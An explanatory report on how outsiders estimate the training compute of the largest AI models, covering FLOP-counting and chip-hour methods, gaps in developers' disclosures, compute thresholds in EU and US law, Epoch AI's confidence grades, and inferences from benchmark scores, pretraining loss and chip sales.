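# Estimating current frontier AI training compute from delayed disclosures and hardware records

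## What is frontier training compute, and why is its latest value unknown?

Frontier training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest AI model released so far. During training, a program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The companies that train at this scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, know roughly how many operations they used. They publish the figure late or never, so outside researchers estimate it from technical reports, chip sales and data centre records.

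These estimates quickly become outdated. The research group Epoch AI keeps the main public database of them, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that pace, frontier training compute rises by almost half in three months, and a figure that was right a year ago is now too low by a factor of nearly five.

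### Operations, chips and training runs

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip since 2023, for 45 days, or about 3.9 million seconds. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. At that speed, the cluster would perform 30,000 × 10^15 × 3.9 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs never reach peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the peak they reach is called utilisation, and at 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

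Developers also use chips from Google and Amazon, and several newer generations of Nvidia chips. To add them up, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents, so a chip that is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100s.

A training run's compute total depends on how operations are counted. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI counts that step as two FLOP, according to the data page for Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on Epoch's database. A developer who counted it as one would report half the total for the same run. Epoch also doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on low-precision numbers counts as much as one on high-precision numbers.

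In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The final training run includes every stage that produced the released model, but not the experiments that came before.

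Sources differ on which computation to count, so two engineers could honestly give different totals for the same model. Our World in Data's figures cover pretraining plus fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. European Commission (2025) guidelines on the Act include an annex on what counts. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers, argues that thresholds cannot work without clear standards for what to count.

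Because frontier training compute grows by multiplication, researchers plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. An estimate three times too high and one three times too low are both about half an order of magnitude from the true value. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that each gridline on Our World in Data's chart marks a thousandfold difference, so very rapid growth looks fairly gentle. Some of the estimates on the chart could be off by a factor of 30 or more.

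### Four quantities that people confuse

A company's chips, its spending and the size of its latest model are separate quantities that can differ by an order of magnitude or more. News reports often treat them as one number.

The compute of a final training run goes into a single model. A developer's research compute is larger because it also includes experiments, failed runs, small trial models and anything the company trained but never released. Total capacity is larger still because it also includes inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. In 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between inference and research. Treating all 1.7 million as a training cluster would therefore overstate the cluster's size by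 about a factor of two, even before excluding experiments.

Spending figures have the same problem. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was just under $10 billion. We can learn little about any one model from this company-wide total unless other sources give the share spent on training and the share of that spent on the final run.

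The fourth quantity is the one this report is after. Let C_i be the compute of model i's final training run and r_i its release date. Frontier training compute at date t is then

F(t) = the largest C_i among all models with r_i ≤ t.

F(t) is a running maximum, so it stays flat until a larger model comes out, then jumps. It depends on very few models. A database could lack nine-tenths of all AI models and still give F(t) exactly, as long as it included the largest one. If every recorded figure were exact, the largest could not exceed the true maximum, but it would be too low if the largest model were missing. Recorded figures are not exact, though, and picking the largest of several noisy estimates favours those that err upward. This upward bias may not cancel the downward bias from missing models.

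Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines the frontier differently, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This group is useful for fitting trends, but its typical member used less compute than the maximum. Epoch's 2025 projections also count distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

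F(t) is the compute used to train the largest released model. Including unreleased models could raise this value but never lower it, and would make it much harder to check, since an unreleased model has no launch date, technical report or users to test it. Epoch AI thought it likely that the largest models at any given time would be publicly known. That assumption is reasonable when looking back over several years but weaker for the current month, because every model spends some time finished but unreleased, and developers can choose not to release one. In this report, "frontier" refers to released models unless the text says otherwise.

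### From chip sale to published figure

A training run leaves traces at different times, and each kind of record catches a different moment.

| Event | Where outsiders can see it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Chip makers' quarterly accounts and estimates from them | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Chips installed | Satellite images, building and power permits, company announcements | Whether the site trains models or serves customers |
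| Training begins | Occasional remarks by executives, leaks | Usually the date itself |
| Training ends | The same remarks and leaks | Usually the date, and how long the run took |
| Model released | The developer's announcement | The compute |
| Figure appears | A technical report, or an outside estimate in a database | How large the error is |

Hardware records are available early, often well before the models trained on that hardware are released. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives a quarterly series in which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Those chips may train a model that comes out a year or more after the sale. Model database entries come later still, because they require the model's release and then enough information to support a compute estimate. Training starts and ends between the chip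 sale and the database entry, and those two dates have the poorest public record, though they would settle most arguments.

Two delays therefore separate the end of a training run from a usable compute figure. The first lasts from the end of training to the model's release, and the developer controls it. The second lasts from the release until a compute figure appears, which for some models never happens. In this report, "reporting delay" always means the second.

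Reporting delays can also make growth appear to slow. When Epoch AI made its 2025 projections, the yearly count of notable models with compute estimates in its database had fallen slightly since 2021. For its middle scenario, Epoch extended the 18 per cent annual growth seen since 2010 and projected 162 such models in 2030. For its aggressive scenario, it assumed that late reporting caused the whole decline, extended the 25 per cent annual growth seen from 2010 to 2021, and projected 310. Much of the difference depends on whether there are recent models missing from the database. Statisticians use the term right truncation when data do not yet include events that have happened recently.

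### How thin the public record is

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public evidence available as of 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems and found training compute figures for 43. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers let anyone download the model, had a figure. Of the 27 closed systems, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, 19 had none, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026.

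Costa calls his sample an audit sample because it is not a census. He chose systems partly because they had either a training compute figure or a result from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. No open-weight system in the sample has a METR result, so an open-weight system without a compute figure had little reason to be included. This may partly explain why all 35 open-weight systems have compute figures. The lack of figures for closed releases in 2026 is harder to explain this way, since those are the prominent models that researchers have tried hardest to measure.

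Costa also warns against treating the gaps as random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer, how it offers the model, and the year. If the newest closed models are also the largest, a trend line through the available points describes different models from those that set the frontier.

Four months later, information about training compute was still scarce. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) summarised an Our World in Data count, based on Epoch's data, in which half of the notable models had no estimate of training compute. A model counts as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, had over a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to train. A separate timeline of the leading models had no figures reported directly by developers, and almost every model from the past year lacked even a crude outside estimate.

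Costa took his compute values mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, so the two counts draw largely on the same database, with different selections of models, and are not independent confirmations. Their agreement shows that the gap persisted into December, but it cannot show that nobody outside the companies has a better number.

Our World in Data labels a model's training compute as reported by its developer if Epoch lists developer reporting as one of its methods for that model. It labels all other figures as estimates by Epoch, including those for a few models with no recorded method. An estimate may be based on a detailed technical paper or on little more than the model's test scores.

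Open models are less well covered than these counts suggest, according to a third study. For *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) read the official documents of 41 open-weight and open-source releases from 17 model families. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led rating of what developers disclose. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for final training compute. Some reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without the detail on method or training stage that the criterion requires.

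Every open system in one sample has a compute figure, even though almost none in the other properly discloses its compute. The samples differ, but this is mainly because outsiders can calculate the number of operations used in training from the size of the training data and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for training data size, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Developers of closed models usually don't disclose either number.

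Islam and Zaman also asked whether disclosure improves from one release to the next. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases across ten model families, the total score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The later releases lost credit for 38 items and gained it for 28; on the compute criteria, they lost credit ten times and gained it six times. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most open families, but version 3 lost credit for final training compute, although its total score was the same as version 2's. DeepSeek's scores, in release order, were 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

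These are small numbers from a selected group. A loss means that neither the later documents nor any earlier ones they explicitly rely on met the requirement, which does not prove that a developer withdrew anything. Each release was also judged by the documents available in 2026, so older models had more time to accumulate them. Still, an estimator cannot assume that the facts about a family's last model carry over to its next, though it is tempting to do so when the next one is released without a report.

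### What forecasters need the number for

AI systems improve because developers use more computation and because researchers find ways to get more out of each operation. Bachler calls the second source of progress "know-how" and points out that, unlike know-how, more computation requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build and which governments or neighbours can block. If most recent progress came from computation, physical limits could slow it down, but if most came from know-how, capabilities could keep jumping with little warning.

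Know-how is the part of a model's improvement that added compute does not explain, so it cannot be estimated without a compute figure. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with ten times the training compute. If the developer actually used five times as much, know-how contributed a factor of two. If the developer used only twice as much, know-how contributed a factor of five. Overestimating compute therefore leads to underestimating know-how by the same factor, and vice versa.

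Forecasters who want to relate capability to compute also need both measurements for the same models. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute figure and a METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% success. Because these seven systems cluster in time and are not a designed sample, a line fitted to them cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better data or algorithms.

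### What the law requires, and who sees it

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models face extra rules because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It is then classed as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and New York has adopted the same threshold.

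The exact training compute of the very largest models hardly affects which rules apply to them. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. The frontier figure matters more for judging whether the thresholds still single out a handful of models. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario, 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The European threshold is ten times lower, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold. The Commission can do so by delegated act, without a new law, but had made no commitment.

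Only the European rules require developers to report the compute figure itself. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, and must include its compute estimate and the method used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The law firm Freshfields notes that this duty can arise before training is complete. The Commission may therefore learn of a large run between the start of training and the release, when public records are poorest.

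Little of this reaches the public. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on their models, but they must publish only a summary of the content they trained on. That summary can help an estimator a little if it gives some indication of the amount of data, but it need not contain a FLOP total.

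The American laws require less. In California, a developer needs to know whether its model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, but the report it must publish with a new frontier model does not have to include the figure. That report covers things such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers report serious safety incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports concern harm rather than training compute.

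New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking the Californian act. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement will give the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held firms, ownership. Developers must also report safety incidents to the department within 72 hours. These items don't include a compute figure, though the department could conceivably ask for more, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls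 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking powers as broad.

Ritchie writes that companies must know their compute "for regulatory reporting". The European notification is the clearest example, and it also shows that a lack of data is not what prevents publication. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments build systems for confidential reporting on, among other things, how developers divide their compute between uses, perhaps with totals released for the whole industry. Such totals would help separate research from inference, but the size of the largest single run cannot be calculated from them.

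## How is the training compute of a single model estimated?

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by counting the arithmetic operations in its training, or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Both methods need information from the developer. When the developer withholds it, researchers use the model's results to estimate how much compute a model that good would have needed.

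### Counting operations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a chip passes numbers through the model's layers in what is called a forward pass. Nearly all the work is multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the product to a running sum, so a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token.

The training program then has to find out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. This backward pass costs twice as much. Suppose a layer holds its parameters in a matrix W and turns an input x into an output y = Wx. The backward pass starts from g, a list of how much the prediction error changes with each number in y. The chip multiplies g by the transpose of W to get the same kind of list for the layer below, and multiplies g by x to find how the error depends on each parameter in W. Each of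 these products takes about two FLOP per parameter, just as the forward pass did. That makes six in all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. A text the model processes three times counts three times toward D. Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch, and a batch in a large run can contain millions of tokens.

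Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its database, allows a check on a small model, the network from *Attention Is All You Need*. That 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Training on 7.5 billion tokens took about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP in total, including the backward pass.

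The network has about 210 million parameters, and the short formula gives 9.5 × 10^18, which is over a third too high. Most of the excess comes from 62 million parameters in the tables that convert tokens into numbers, because looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are such a small share that analysts can ignore them.

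The formula also omits part of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. This part grows with the length of the text, so it is small for the 20-token sentences in Epoch's example and larger for a model trained on long documents.

The formula needs another adjustment for the many recent models that are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 with all parameters. Counting all parameters would wrongly move the model from below the European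 threshold of 10^25 FLOP to above the Californian threshold of 10^26.

### Counting chip time

The hardware method uses the calculation from the example of 30,000 H100s in the previous section:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Developers rarely give all four inputs. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), but gave neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company was training the model in 2020, and looked up the V100's peak speed in that format, 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. It then assumed 30 per cent utilisation and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

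According to Epoch, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, so not knowing the utilisation leaves the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

Even a published utilisation figure can mislead. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token. For the same run, an engineer who counts all eight would report utilisation a third higher than one who counts only the six that the model strictly requires.

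### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a historical case by now and far from the frontier. It remains useful because Meta disclosed enough to try both methods: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and about 30.8 million H100-hours. The model isn't a mixture of experts, so every parameter is active for every token. The operation count is

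6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the hardware count, 30.8 million hours is about 1.11 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the middle of Epoch's range, the result is

1.1 × 10^26 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 16 per cent more than the operation count, or less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. The two would match if utilisation averaged 35 per cent over all those hours. An average that low is plausible if the total includes hours that the chips lost to failures and restarts, or hours spent on post-training, whose tokens are not among the 15.6 trillion. Adding the omitted attention work would also narrow the gap, by raising the operation count.

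The agreement is a weaker test than it looks, because utilisation could be anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent, and the hardware method would have agreed with any operation count from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25. The comparison could reveal a total that was wrong by a factor of three, but probably not one that was wrong by a fifth. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless discusses agreement between the two methods as a way for regulators to verify a declared total. The comparison would be much more informative for a regulator that could demand the utilisation logs than it is for an outsider.

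### Where the two counts part

Llama 3.1's training compute is easy to estimate because the model had one long pretraining run and used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Newer models are harder to estimate, and often one of the two methods overestimates their compute while the other underestimates it.

The number format used in training affects the hardware count but not the operation count, because the model needs the same number of multiplications in 8-bit as in 16-bit. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an analyst who wrongly assumes 16-bit training can end up with half the true total. The real speed-up is less than twofold, because developers who train in 8-bit keep some steps in higher precision. The analyst also needs to know which format a utilisation figure refers to, since 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak is 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

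Reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute. The model generates attempts at a task, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, and training on those attempts takes another six. If a developer generated half as many tokens in this stage as it had used in pretraining, and trained on all of them, the stage would add two-thirds to the pretraining total, which an operation count based only on pretraining tokens would leave out.

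Chip-hours can include the reinforcement learning stage, but the utilisation usually assumed is too high for it. The model generates its answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. For a model with a long reinforcement learning stage, counting operations is therefore likely to underestimate training compute, and counting hardware is likely to overestimate it.

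A few years ago, counting only pretraining compute caused little error. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the rest made an estimate at most about 10 per cent too low. If a developer now uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning halves the estimate.

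Estimators have to decide whether to count the compute that a different model used to write synthetic training data. Suppose a large model with a trillion active parameters writes the training text for a small one with 100 billion. The large model uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP to write each token, over three times the 6 × 10^11 FLOP that the small one uses to train on it. Neither method counts the compute used for writing if the large model ran on other chips, perhaps months earlier.

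Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises the same question. The student's own training may take little compute, but its abilities depend on the teacher's much larger training run. Adding the teacher's compute to every student would count that run many times, while leaving it out makes the student look unusually efficient.

Developers also build new models by training old ones further. An estimate based on a cluster's size and the months since the last release then covers only the newest stage. If the developer says which model the new one was built from, an estimator can calculate the compute of each stage from its own parameter and token counts, then add the stages together. Epoch includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the total, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. Anyone comparing two entries therefore has to check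 whether a long post-training stage was counted in the total or in the fine-tuning column.

Erben and colleagues proposed rules for European regulators on which computation to count. Their study appeared in a collection of external reports for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They propose counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in deployed models" by default, with specific exclusions allowed under set criteria. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which all change the released model's parameters. A teacher model's earlier training contributes less directly, and the study gives separate guidance on attributing compute in distillation, mixtures of experts and merged models.

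Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence. Several companies had released reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had published much about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Much of their guidance is therefore based on general lessons from limited data and on informal conversations with companies' employees. They say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

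### What Epoch's confidence grades mean

If the grades in Epoch's database are right, a model's true training compute lies within the grade's stated factor of the estimate 90 per cent of the time. Because frontier training compute grows by a factor of about 4.6 a year, each grade's factor can also be expressed as the time the frontier takes to grow by that much.

| Grade | 90 per cent interval | Equivalent frontier growth | Typical basis |
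|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | About 9 months | The developer gave the figure, or only utilisation is unknown |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | About 18 months | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | About 27 months | Chips and training time are themselves guesses |

MedBERT, a model trained on medical records, is in the middle grade instead of the top one because its training details are incomplete. Its developers reported a week of training on a single V100, but not the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch AI calculates that the missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is in the lowest grade because Epoch had to guess the hardware and the length of the run from second-hand reports.

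For the newest closed models, the lowest grade of estimate is often the only realistic one, and it is too imprecise to be very informative. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP is compatible with anything from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that runs from below the European threshold to far above any model in Epoch's 2025 count.

The grades can also overstate the error in a compute estimate. Epoch gives each entry a single grade, based on the least certain of three values: compute, number of parameters or size of the training data. If a developer published its exact FLOP total, the entry could still get a low grade because Epoch had to guess the amount of data. "Confident" also covers both exact figures and estimates that are off by a factor of two. Error bars based on the grades therefore need to reflect the estimation method too.

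### Working back from benchmark scores

When there is no usable information about chips, parameters or data, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models with known compute to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. The curve is S-shaped because scores start near chance and flatten out as they approach 100 per cent. Epoch then uses the curve to find the compute at which a typical model would reach the unknown model's score. Using many benchmarks reduces the noise, and Epoch checks the result by holding some scores back and seeing whether the estimate stays reasonable. It also considers what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

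The weak point is the assumption that the model is typical. Let E be a model's algorithmic efficiency (Bachler's "know-how") relative to a reference model, and let C be its training compute. Its benchmark score depends on the product E × C, known as effective compute. A model five times as efficient as those used to fit the curve will therefore appear to have used five times as much compute as it did.

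When Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, it tries to compare the model with others of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it fitted the relationship between compute and scores using only models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because Epoch already assumed that relationship in making them.

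Training efficiency changes a lot over time, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on selected combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two simply multiply, the same score needed about 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019. An analyst who ignored these gains would overestimate a 2025 model's compute by more than a factor of ten.

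However, correcting a frontier estimate by a factor of 44 would be rash, because Patel and Han's largest models used 10^19 FLOP, nearly four million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Many improvements help large models more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixtures of experts might save about 10 per cent of compute at 10^20 FLOP but 75 per cent at 10^25. The efficiency factor may therefore depend on scale as well as year, and the developers who could measure it at the frontier don't publish it.

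### Working back from pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids one of these problems because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model a text it has not seen, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them:

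L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means it is about 47 per cent. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

Developers used to keep these numbers private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Twelve days later, his counterpart at Anthropic replied by publishing that company's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

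The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 copied many of the values from the charts. Its article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) shows them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
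| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Losses are comparable only within one company, because OpenAI used text from its own codebase and Anthropic used a different dataset. A loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean Claude is three times as good as GPT. The capability scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

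Benchmark scores suggest that o3 used more training compute than GPT-4.5, but pretraining loss suggests the opposite. Reinforcement learning explains much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and loss measured before that stage cannot reflect it. Pretraining loss can therefore at best give the pretraining part of the total compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds the same effect in a larger sample. In open-weight reasoning models, the capability score at a fixed loss rises 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. A loss curve would therefore miss about half of the progress in those models. It is unknown whether closed models behave the same way.

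OpenAI's curve bends sharply in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an article from a Swedish technology news site.

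It would be easy to read this as a sudden jump in training compute. Researchers often describe the relationship between loss and compute with a curve of this form:

L = L₀ + A × (E × C)^(−α)

No amount of training can reduce the loss below L₀, because the next token is never fully predictable. A and α are constants found by experiment. Compute and efficiency enter the equation only as the product E × C, so doubling either has the same effect on the loss. The curve could bend because OpenAI used much more compute, because its methods became much better, or because of a mixture of the two.

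Even the product is uncertain, because OpenAI has published neither α nor the floor for its test data. If α is set to 0.1 for illustration, the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would require effective compute to rise by a factor of about 5.5 with a floor of zero, or about 75 with a floor of 0.5.

Outside evidence about the period favours a mixture of more compute and better methods. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. A company executive then described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once, and scaled up on computing capacity it already had. gw offers this only as a default explanation, and it seems a sensible one,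 but gw gives no figure for how much of the fall came from compute.

Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the flat stretch but doesn't explain the bend well. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact. He doubts this himself, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

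Changes in training data are harder to dismiss. Patel and Han declined to compare their models by loss on a fixed text because they had trained them on different datasets. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, with no extra compute and perhaps little gain elsewhere. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also notes that developers can change the loss without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they reduce the size of parameter updates near the end of training.

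If effective compute had jumped, one might expect benchmark scores to jump too, but neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break at that time. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that gains in this skill had kept benchmark scores rising while the loss was flat. This hypothesis comes from a lightly reviewed research note. If it is right, the steady capability trend is compatible with a real break in pretraining, and the lack of a matching jump is weak evidence about compute.

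Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. It was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, then reached 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Anthropic stated on the day it published this curve that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so someone with only the curve might overestimate the increase in compute. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithmic progress, which he says has made total compute a poorer guide to capability than loss.

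Raschka wished that the OpenAI chart had training FLOP on its horizontal axis. That would separate compute from efficiency, but it would also reveal the totals that developers keep secret. Developers could partly separate the two by publishing only the losses of a few medium-sized test runs at stated FLOP totals, repeated for each generation of methods on the same text. Outsiders could then measure how E had changed at those sizes and would only have to extrapolate that change to the largest run.

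## What do chip sales show about computing capacity now?

A developer can keep a model's size and training data secret, but most of the companies that make its chips are publicly traded and must publish their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses those accounts to estimate how much AI computing power the world has. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. This total doesn't show which chips trained which model, but the supply of chips does limit how large training runs can be and how long they can keep growing faster than that supply.

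### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from a chip maker's quarterly revenue, splits it between chip types, and divides each part by that type's average price to get the number of chips sold. Multiplying by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents:

H = Σ (R × s_k / p_k) × h_k

Here R is the quarter's revenue from AI chips, s_k is the share of it from chip type k, p_k is that chip's average price, and h_k is its speed measured in H100s. Adding up the results for all quarters since 2022 gives the stock.

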